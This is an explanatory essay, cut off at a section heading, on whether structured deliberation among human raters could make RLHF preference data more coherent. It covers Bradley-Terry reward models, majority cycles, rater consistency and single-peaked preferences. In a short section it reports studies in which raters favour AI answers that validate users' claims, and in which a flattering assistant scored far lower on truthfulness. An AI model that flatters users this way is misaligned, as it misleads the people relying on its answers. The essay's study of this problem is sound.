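# Can structured deliberation among raters produce more coherent preference data for AI alignment?

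## What is preference data, and what would make it coherent?

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers from a language model people judged better. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers use preference data to train and evaluate them. The people who make the judgements, called raters, usually work alone. Each one reads a question and two answers, then picks one without hearing why another rater picked the other. Raters could instead exchange reasons, under a set procedure, before giving a final judgement. Whether this would make the data more coherent depends on which of at least four properties "coherent" refers to, because discussion could improve one without improving the others.

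### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on example dialogues until it answers questions. The model then produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score, which should be higher for the sort of answer that raters tend to pick. Finally, the first model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

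Raters take no part in that last stage. The reward model replaces their judgments, so anything it didn't learn from their choices is lost.

Developers ask raters to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one or, harder still, writing rules for what makes an answer good. Some interfaces also let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five-point or eight-point scale. In the early work that used the eight-point scale, the developers kept only which answer the rater preferred when they trained the reward model. AI models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, and Lambert reports that in academic work these synthetic data perform about as well as human data. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

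### How choices become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then the gap, d, is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the gap. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

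Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. For each choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picked A and 1.31 when the rater picked B. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty. If two thirds of raters pick A, the gap between the scores settles at 0.69, where the formula gives A a probability of two thirds.

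Gaps add up, so if two thirds of raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, the two gaps of 0.69 sum to 1.39. The formula then predicts that 80 percent of raters prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared the two. The method can therefore fill in the remaining comparisons from a small number of judgements, but it only works if people's preferences actually follow this pattern.

### Four meanings of coherence

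*Stability* means that a rater who sees the same two answers again later picks the same one. *Transitivity* means that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Agreement* means that different raters pick the same answer. The last property is the *absence of majority cycles*, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

Preference data can have some of these properties without the others. A rater who always picks the longer answer can be perfectly stable and transitive. If three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A, the two groups disagree about every pair, but the majority preference follows the larger group and contains no cycle. Full agreement among transitive raters would rule out cycles, but it isn't obviously desirable on a contested moral or political question.

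Developers often can't tell which of these properties an ordinary training set has. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory offers AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons from a small group of people. Testing stability requires showing the same rater the same pair twice. Testing transitivity requires one rater to judge all three pairs among three answers, and looking for majority cycles requires several raters to do so. There are reasons to expect problems on all of these tests, even before anyone measures how inconsistent raters are. Lambert notes that people's preferences can shift over a long run of labelling, and that the way an interface displays the options can influence the choice.

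Researchers differ most in principle about agreement among raters. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared truth. On that view, more agreement means less noise. But if raters hold different values, their disagreement is information about the population, and a procedure that removes the disagreement may lose that information.

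### Three careful raters and a cycle

Majority cycles can arise even when nobody has made a mistake. Condorcet published an example in 1785, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives several versions of it. Three raters rank three answers, the first as A > B > C, the second as B > C > A, and the third as C > A > B.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
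| A or B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, two to one |

Even if each rater's preferences are transitive and perfectly stable, the group can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. There is then no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that no other option beats in a pairwise majority vote.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can match the win rates for all three pairs in these nine judgements. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, so adding the score gaps predicts that 80 percent prefer A to C, but only a third do. Halpern and colleagues present a result showing that, with enough data and a reward model free to give each answer any score, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their average win rate against the other candidates. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B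 and one third with C, an average of one half. B and C also average one half, so all three answers get the same score, and the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance for each answer in every pair.

Three raters with firm, conflicting rankings therefore produce the same reward scores as three raters who tossed coins. Taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't help, because each answer then wins one comparison and loses one.

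Equal scores also give the next training stage no basis for favouring one answer over another. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving an answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, so answers with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities. If the model gave answer A seven times as often as answer C before training, it will still do so afterwards, even though two of the three raters prefer C.

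The tie also depends on raters judging every pair equally often. Suppose they judge A against B twice as often as either of the other pairs, with the same two-to-one splits throughout. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A ranks first only because of how many comparisons the developer collected for each pair. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) describes the same effect in tournaments where some pairings are more common than others, and calls the result an "illusory ranking". This seems at least as worrying as the tie, because a developer who looks at the scores sees a clear order and no sign of a problem.

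### When a reward can match the majority

The problem extends beyond Bradley-Terry. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) counts a reward as capturing a group's preferences if it scores one answer above another whenever more than half the group prefers the first. This standard is lenient, since the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. The paper proves that for any set of three or more answers, such a reward exists if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

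They assume that no pair of answers splits the group exactly in half. An odd number of raters guarantees this if every rater judges every pair.

No scores can match a cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. If there are no ties and no cycles, the majority's preferences put the answers in a single order from best to worst, and any scores that decrease down that order will match those preferences. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer looking for cycles need only check triples.

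The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that Bradley-Terry training will find it. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, so there is no cycle and A is the Condorcet winner. But A's average win rate is 60 percent, while B, which everyone prefers to C, averages 70 percent. Bradley-Terry therefore puts B first, so removing cycles from the data would not by itself make the reward follow the majority. Some people would call B the better compromise, and the Borda rule has long had defenders for this reason.

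For three answers, Liu and colleagues simulated the possible ways of dividing a population among the six rankings and found a cycle in about 6 percent of them. They also prove that, with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that each rater draws a strict ranking independently from a particular random process, which lets some answers be more popular than others, but only within fixed limits. With a very large number of answers, many will then be nearly equal in popularity, and a cycle among those may do little harm. Preference datasets also usually compare only two or four answers per prompt. Developers therefore have good reason to look for cycles, but they can't reliably estimate from this proof how many they will find.

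Preference models can also accommodate cycles by giving up the single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a preference model that represents each answer by several numbers, and reports that it can reproduce cyclic preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot. Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward and trains a model to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any rival model. For the three raters above, the trained model would give A, B and C a third of the time each. Anyone who proposes discussion among raters as a cure for cycles has to consider these methods, which change the mathematics without changing what raters do.

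### Coherent and still wrong

Data could pass all four tests and still teach a model the wrong thing. If a hundred raters always picked the longer answer, their data would pass, but a model trained on it would learn only to prefer length. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a labeller who rewards a false answer for its confidence.

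Flattery is the error that researchers have measured most directly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far answers in three preference datasets validated the user's claims. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, which a good answer should push back on, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. It was +3.4 points in an Anthropic dataset labelled by paid crowdworkers. In Community Alignment, which gathers comparisons from raters in five countries to study diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less validating answer, with a margin of −2.3 points.

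Across all kinds of claim, the margin was +8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, +10.6 in the Anthropic dataset and +1.5 in Community Alignment, and part of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of how the raters worked. Even so, a 23-point lean towards validating bad moral claims would improve Chatbot Arena's score on any measure of agreement.

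In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar split between approval and accuracy. They created four versions of an assistant by varying one model's instructions. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9 percent on a truthfulness test, compared with 59.6 percent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 percent for the most flattering one. Roughly 400 people then used the assistants, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Because they rated whole conversations rather than choosing between two answers, the results bear on preference data only indirectly. They do suggest that people may consistently and sincerely favour a less reliable assistant.

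### Labelling alone and deliberating

In independent labelling, each rater judges alone, and the developer then combines the judgements by a rule such as majority vote. The classic argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Grossi also proves. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each rater has a two-in-three chance of spotting it, independently of the others. A majority of three raters is then right 74 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the group grows. The argument holds only if a right answer exists, raters do better than chance, and their errors are independent.

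Deliberation, in the sense that matters here, is an exchange of reasons among raters, about the items or about the criteria for judging them, before each gives a final judgement. Speaking time is balanced, and nobody has a duty to agree. That last condition separates deliberation from the common practice of having annotators talk until they settle on one label. (OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced, is a different thing: it trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.)

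Bhattacharjee and colleagues used something close to deliberation when they checked their AI grader. Three of them labelled 299 prompts and answers independently, then discussed the cases where they disagreed before each gave a final label of their own. The grader matched the majority of these final labels on 92 percent of items. A discussion like this could resolve disagreements that came from misreading a question but leave those that came from different values, and the final labels would show which disagreements remained.

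Discussion may also help with cycles if it leads raters to see the answers as lying along one common line, a condition that voting theorists call single-peaked preferences. But raters who talk to each other lose the independence that the jury theorem requires. Three matching judgements after a discussion may reflect one persuasive speaker, yet they get the same score on a measure of agreement as judgements from three people who each worked out the answer. The details of the deliberative protocol, the fixed procedure that sets who discusses what, for how long, and how raters record their judgements, therefore matter. If raters record their judgements both before and after they talk, a developer can see who changed their mind and in which direction.

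## How consistent are raters who work alone?

Researchers have studied some of the four kinds of coherence much more than others. They know a good deal about how often raters agree with each other and a little about how often a rater repeats a choice. They have almost no evidence on transitivity or majority cycles from people who compare chatbot answers.

### Asking the same rater twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on personal information about them, directly tested how stable raters' choices are. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0 percent). The rate was 73.9 percent (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer "much better"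 and 58.6 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it only "slightly better".

A rater who tossed a coin both times would repeat a choice half the time, while one who had an 80 percent chance of picking a favourite each time would repeat it 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). So the result fits raters who have real leanings but go against them about one time in five. With only 75 comparisons, though, the margin of error on the repeat rate is around 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The researchers still took that gap seriously enough to build and test their reward model on only the 291 "much better" judgements, out of 673 that favoured one answer.

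Raters seem more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then scored 24 of the pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for similarity of form and 19 times for similarity of meaning, and the average change was a third of a point or less. Repeating an exact score on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same one of two answers again. These raters were judging similarity rather than preference, but the contrast suggests that some of the instability comes from asking people which answer is "better" without saying in what way.

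### When there may be no preference to repeat

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some judgements are unstable because the rater never had an opinion. They place judgements on a spectrum according to how much each one reveals about the rater's values. *Non-attitudes*, at the bottom, are answers from people who have no view and respond because someone asked. The idea goes back to Converse (1964), who found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers. *Constructed preferences* carry some information, but the rater forms them on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording can produce a different answer. *Genuine preferences* hold up over time and across wordings, and they predict what people do. The paper also describes *measurement artifacts*, which occur when the rater misunderstood the task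 or didn't read the answer.

The team proposes four checks for telling these apart. A developer can show a rater the same item on different days, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or see whether the rater takes a similar position on several items that involve the same value. None of these checks would reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because each could be perfectly consistent.

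Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, also on a 100-point scale. The team found pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

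Both rates probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical answers, so in the others the rater may have been reacting to a difference between the answers. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that ought to change the score. By the paper's own classification, in about 106 of the 240 cases the rater had correctly scored the more harmful prompt well above the milder one. (An appendix reports inconsistency in about 55 percent of a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two PRISM figures.)

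Inconsistent scores are harder to explain away when the answer is identical. The team found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model twice and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. One rater gave a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

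The researchers sorted these cases by their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it's unsurprising that they classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and they classified none of those four as non-attitudes. The PRISM cases therefore show that people score small talk erratically, but not that people lack opinions on moral questions, where the paper's argument matters most.

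PluriHarms gives better evidence on serious content, because three of its prompt pairs made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points in 70.8 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Gaps of more than 30 points were much more common for the reactor pair (24.2 percent) than for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5.0 percent). But three pairs is very few, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

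### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they measured inconsistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculating how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference.

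Most raters' ratios averaged below 1, so their scores had some structure. But the more consistent half, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent raters therefore made the group stricter, whereas random noise would not push scores in any particular direction.

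An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 17 prompts make up 11.3 percent of the total, so the headline figure may combine the two counts. Drawing from a random half would also have changed some close verdicts, but the simulation didn't test this.

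A more serious problem is that the ratio can count finer distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose one rater gives every self-harm prompt 95, while another gives the mild ones 30 and the severe ones 90. The second rater's scores vary more within the theme, but that may be because this rater separates mild prompts from severe ones. A lenient rater who saves high scores for the worst cases could look inconsistent for the same reason. The result does show that the choice of raters changes the verdict on a fair number of prompts. But the filter may have removed raters who held a particular point of view, so it's much less clear that it removed noise.

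Screening out unreliable people in advance probably wouldn't help much either. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, which varied more between themes than between people.

### Why raters disagree with each other

Far more data exist on agreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11 and 15 percent respectively, raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

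Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
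| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues found that errors played a part in only a minority of disagreements, and concluded that most come from "individual predilections". That conclusion may be premature, because they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters to judge the same pairs again. When three of the researchers labelled the causes independently, they agreed only moderately.

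Inconsistency in each rater's choices could alone produce a lot of disagreement between raters. If four raters had identical tastes and each picked the answer they liked better 80 percent of the time, as the memory study's repeat rate would suggest, all four would pick the same answer only 41 percent of the time. The tasks and definitions differ too much to apply that figure directly to MultiPref, but disagreement between raters is hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater disagrees with themselves.

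*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) measured how often raters agreed with each other and with themselves across two formats. 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, both by choosing between the two answers and by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5. The same two students judged each pair in both formats. They gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) 59 percent of the time when choosing directly, and 54 percent of the time when their separate scores were converted into preferences. A single student's verdicts matched across the two formats only 60 percent of the time, so changing the format altered a verdict about as often as changing the rater. The difference is larger after correcting for chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, students scored 0.50 with themselves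 across formats and 0.40 with each other when choosing directly.

Raters also disagreed about different items in the two formats. The overlap between the most disputed items in each was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items stay ambiguous when the format changes. Random mistakes by raters would also keep the overlap low, so format may not explain all of the difference. Either way, a developer who selects "controversial" items for discussion from one round of labelling may find that many of them aren't controversial in the next.

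How people read is related to how much they agree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text except where raters moved their mouse, and recorded what 300 people looked at while judging 1,000 pairs. Raters tended to skip the later parts of answers. They reread something in 54 percent of cases, and those who reread an answer tended to agree more with the other raters. Agreement was lower when raters read for a long time or moved back and forth a lot, perhaps because those pairs were harder. The study didn't make anyone reread, so it can't show that rereading would raise agreement.

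### Has anyone counted the cycles?

Researchers in this field have rarely studied whether one person's preferences are transitive. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The usual ways of collecting data also hide intransitivity. A rater who gives every answer a score, as in HelpSteer2, or who ranks several answers at once, can't produce a cycle even if separate comparisons would have revealed one.

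Three raters can rank three answers in 216 ways, and 12 of those produce a majority cycle. Random rankings would therefore produce a cycle 5.6 percent of the time, close to the 6 percent in the simulation by Liu and colleagues. Real people's rankings usually resemble each other more than random ones do, which should make cycles rarer.

Election data support this, with exceptions. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner, compared with only 73.6 percent of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. The other 26.4 percent aren't all cycles, because a tie can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in about 96 percent of elections in datasets where voters' rankings were very similar, and in a smaller share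 elsewhere. A panel of five raters may have more in common with a small online poll than with a city election.

The closest thing to a count for language models comes from Chatbot Arena votes. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations involving 20 models and found a cycle among three weak ones, in which GPT4All beat RWKV, RWKV beat ChatGLM, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports the same three models as a failure of transitivity, and reports that GPT-4 beat every other model the paper considered. Twenty models make 190 pairings, so each pairing had about 174 votes on average, and with that few votes a 54–46 split could be due to chance.

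More recent votes from the same site seem to contain no cycle among the top models. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a voting rule that spreads its choice over several models when the leaders form a cycle. With all the votes pooled, the rule chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All of these are contests between models, pooled over thousands of prompts and voters. A reward model, however, has to score different answers to the same prompt, and nobody seems to have published a good count of majority cycles among such answers. Papers that describe human preferences as cyclic tend to rely on other evidence. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites older work on human choice and tests its method on synthetic cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built its cyclic dataset by combining ratings on different criteria,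 so that one answer might beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness.

A proper count of cycles may be possible with existing data. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the 3,603 raters behind Community Alignment ranked answers to prompts that the researchers had written in advance. If enough of them ranked the same answers, someone could check each set of three answers for a cycle. Until someone does, there is no baseline for showing that deliberation reduces cycles. If the true rate were 1 percent, deliberation would have little room to reduce it.

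### Cycles in AI judges

Researchers have counted cycles in AI judges (language models that compare answers in place of people) much more often than in human raters. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found intransitive preferences 10.8 percent of the time with a small Llama 3 model, while *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* reports a rate of 2.0 percent for one set of GPT-4o judgements. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), larger models in a family generally produce fewer intransitive preferences, but one judge can produce many more than another and still match human rankings about as well.

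These rates can't stand in for human ones. An AI judge that contradicts itself resembles one inconsistent rater, not a group whose majority preferences form a cycle. This distinction isn't always clear, though. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several rankings explained a model's choices better than a single ranking with noise. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests that AI judges tend to produce cycles when answers are nearly equal in quality, or when each is best in a different respect. Both conditions seem likely to matter for people too, but this is a guess.

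### Four sources of disagreement

Raters who work alone disagree for at least four reasons: they make careless mistakes, the criteria are unclear, they have no opinion on the question, and their values differ. No dataset measures all four together, so nobody can say how much each contributes. Discussion would probably affect each one very differently.

Slips are the easiest to fix. If one rater skipped the end of an answer and missed a false claim there, another rater can point it out. But the first rater might catch it with less effort by reading the answer again, so a fair test of discussion would compare it with having raters judge the pair a second time alone.

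Deliberation is more promising when the criteria are unclear. Two raters who understand "helpful" differently will keep disagreeing however carefully they read, and repeat tests won't show why. By talking, they could discover the difference within minutes. Many disagreements about length and format may be of this kind, since the raters might accept a common standard if they knew who the answer was for. Once they have found the ambiguity, the developer can clarify the instructions for everyone else, so a few discussions might improve a large amount of independent labelling.

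When raters have no opinion, agreement after discussion can be misleading. People who don't care how a chatbot replies to "Hello" may adopt whatever the first speaker suggests, which would make the data look more coherent without adding information. It would be better to let them record "no preference". On a question with more substance, hearing reasons could help someone form a view, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that half-formed preferences "may crystallize with deliberation". They base the category of half-formed preferences on a single case and didn't test whether deliberation has this effect. A developer could test it by asking the same raters again, alone, a week or two after the discussion.

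Real differences of value should mostly survive discussion. *PluriHarms* reports that raters' education and past experience of toxic content, together with the content of the prompt, help explain who disagrees with whom about harm, which suggests that some of the disagreement is systematic. Discussion might change a few raters' minds by raising a consequence they hadn't considered. For the others, it would mainly help establish what they disagree about. For example, two raters may agree that an answer is risky and differ only on whether adults should be free to take the risk. Whether developers should preserve that disagreement depends on whom the data should represent.

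## Why might discussion remove cycles from group preferences?

Discussion can remove a majority cycle if it leads raters to see the answers as lying along one line, with each rater liking an answer less the further it lies from their favourite. The raters don't have to get any closer to agreeing on which answer is best. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities can't cycle when everyone's rankings fit such a line. The claim that discussion leads people to share a line is more disputed.

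### Rankings that fit on a line

Suppose a chatbot gives three answers to a medical question: a cautious one (a), a balanced one (b) and a blunt one (c). We can place them on a line in that order and write abc for a ranking with a first and c last. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if, on each side of the rater's favourite, the rater prefers answers closer to it over those further away.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. A ranking is single-peaked exactly when the rater never puts an answer below both an answer to its left and an answer to its right. With three answers, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last (Conitzer, *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, 2009). If the answers are ordered a, b, c from left to right, the rankings abc, bac, bca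 and cba pass, while acb and cab fail.

One person's ranking always fits some line, because the answers can go in that person's order of preference. The condition is restrictive only for a group, where the same line has to fit everyone's ranking.

Black's proof can be illustrated with nine raters whose rankings all fit one line, arranged from left to right by their favourite answers. The fifth rater is in the middle, and m is that rater's favourite. For any answer x to the left of m, the fifth rater and the four to the right all prefer m, because their favourites are at m or to its right, and x is further from those favourites than m is, on the same side. So m gets at least five of the nine votes against x. The same argument in reverse covers every answer to the right of m, so m beats every other answer and is the Condorcet winner.

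We can find the rest of the order by removing m and repeating the same steps. The rankings of the remaining answers still fit the line, so each round produces a new winner. The majority's preferences therefore form a single order from best to worst. With an even number of raters, some pairs may tie, but Elkind and colleagues show that strict majorities still can't form a cycle.

### Measuring how close a group comes

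A large group will almost never fit one line perfectly, so List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measure how close it comes. Their measure, proximity to single-peakedness (S), is the largest share of the group whose rankings all fit the same line.

With three answers, a line depends only on which answer is in the middle, and the only people who don't fit it are those who rank that answer last. The line that fits the most people has the answer with the fewest last places in the middle, so S is 1 minus that answer's share of last places. The three shares add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3 and S is at least 2/3.

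With k answers, the best line fits at least 2^(k−1)/k! of the group. A ranking that is single-peaked on a given line must put one of the two end answers last, then one of the two ends of what remains second-last, and so on, so 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings fit the line. Each ranking also fits that same fraction of the possible lines, so the average line fits that fraction of the group and the best line fits at least as much. The lower bound is 8/24, or 1/3, for four answers and 2/15 for five.

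These floors make S easy to misread. With three answers, an S of 0.7 is close to the lowest possible value, though it may seem respectable. The floor can be even higher for small panels. Five raters can't spread their last-place rankings evenly over three answers, so their S is always at least 0.8.

A high S also doesn't rule out a cycle. If four raters hold abc, four hold bca and one holds cab, then S is 8/9, yet a beats b by five to four, b beats c by eight to one, and c beats a by five to four. Only S = 1 guarantees that there is no cycle. When List and colleagues generated a million random sets of rankings over three options, groups with higher S were more likely to have a Condorcet winner.

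### How talking might produce a shared line

In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, the political philosopher Christian List (2002) proposed a reason why discussion should raise S. He distinguished substantive agreement, which is agreement on which option is best, from "meta-level" agreement, which is agreement on the dimension along which the options differ. He argued that meta-level agreement is the more realistic result to expect from discussion. Earlier writers had hoped that rational discussion would end in unanimity and make voting unnecessary. List thought this unrealistic, since people can accept all the same facts about a new factory and still disagree on whether jobs matter more than clean air.

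List set out the hypothesis in three parts, and he and the political theorist John Dryzek developed it further in 2003. Discussion first leads people to identify one shared dimension, and then to agree on where each option sits on it. Finally, each person picks a favourite position and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

List and colleagues illustrate this with energy policy. People who discuss how to generate electricity may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal the cheapest and dirtiest option, wind the most expensive and cleanest, and gas in between. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost does the reverse. Although these rankings are opposite, both fit the same line from the cheapest option to the cleanest.

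Some of the three parts are more plausible than others. List suggests, as a simplification, that which dimension matters is a normative question, where the options lie on it is a factual one, and ranking them by distance is a matter of rationality. He expects discussion to help with facts and perhaps with rationality, but concedes that agreement on what matters is "a much more demanding requirement".

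S can also rise without any of this because, as List and colleagues point out, people may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings fit a line, their followers' rankings will too, even if the followers have never thought about the dimension. Raters on a panel might likewise copy whichever colleague sounds most expert, so a rise in S doesn't by itself show that anyone understands the issue better.

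### Nine raters before and after

Suppose nine raters rank a cautious, a balanced and a blunt answer from best to worst. At first, three raters choose cautious, balanced, blunt; three choose balanced, blunt, cautious; and three choose blunt, cautious, balanced. After they talk, the last three change their ranking to blunt, balanced, cautious.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
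| Three raters | abc | abc |
| Three raters | bca | bca |
| Three raters | cab | cba |
| a or b | a, six to three | b, six to three |
| b or c | b, six to three | b, six to three |
| c or a | c, six to three | c, six to three |
| S | 2/3 | 1 |

Before the discussion, the majority's preferences form a cycle. Afterwards, b beats both other answers. Nobody has changed their favourite, so first choices are still split three, three and three. The only change is that the three raters who liked the blunt answer best have swapped their second and third choices. Perhaps they thought the balanced answer was evasive until someone pointed out that it gives the same diagnosis as the blunt answer in gentler words.

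A developer who tracked only agreement would miss the change, because every pair splits six to three before and after. The change would appear in the scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model. If raters judge every pair equally often, the cycle again produces three equal scores, while the second set of judgements gives b about 0.47, c 0 and a −0.47. So the argument for discussion doesn't depend on persuading people to want the same thing, which is its main attraction for anyone who wants to keep real differences of value in the data.

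The example assumes, however, that the discussion has the right effect. Critics have questioned each of the steps that would bring it about.

### Is a shared dimension easier to reach than agreement?

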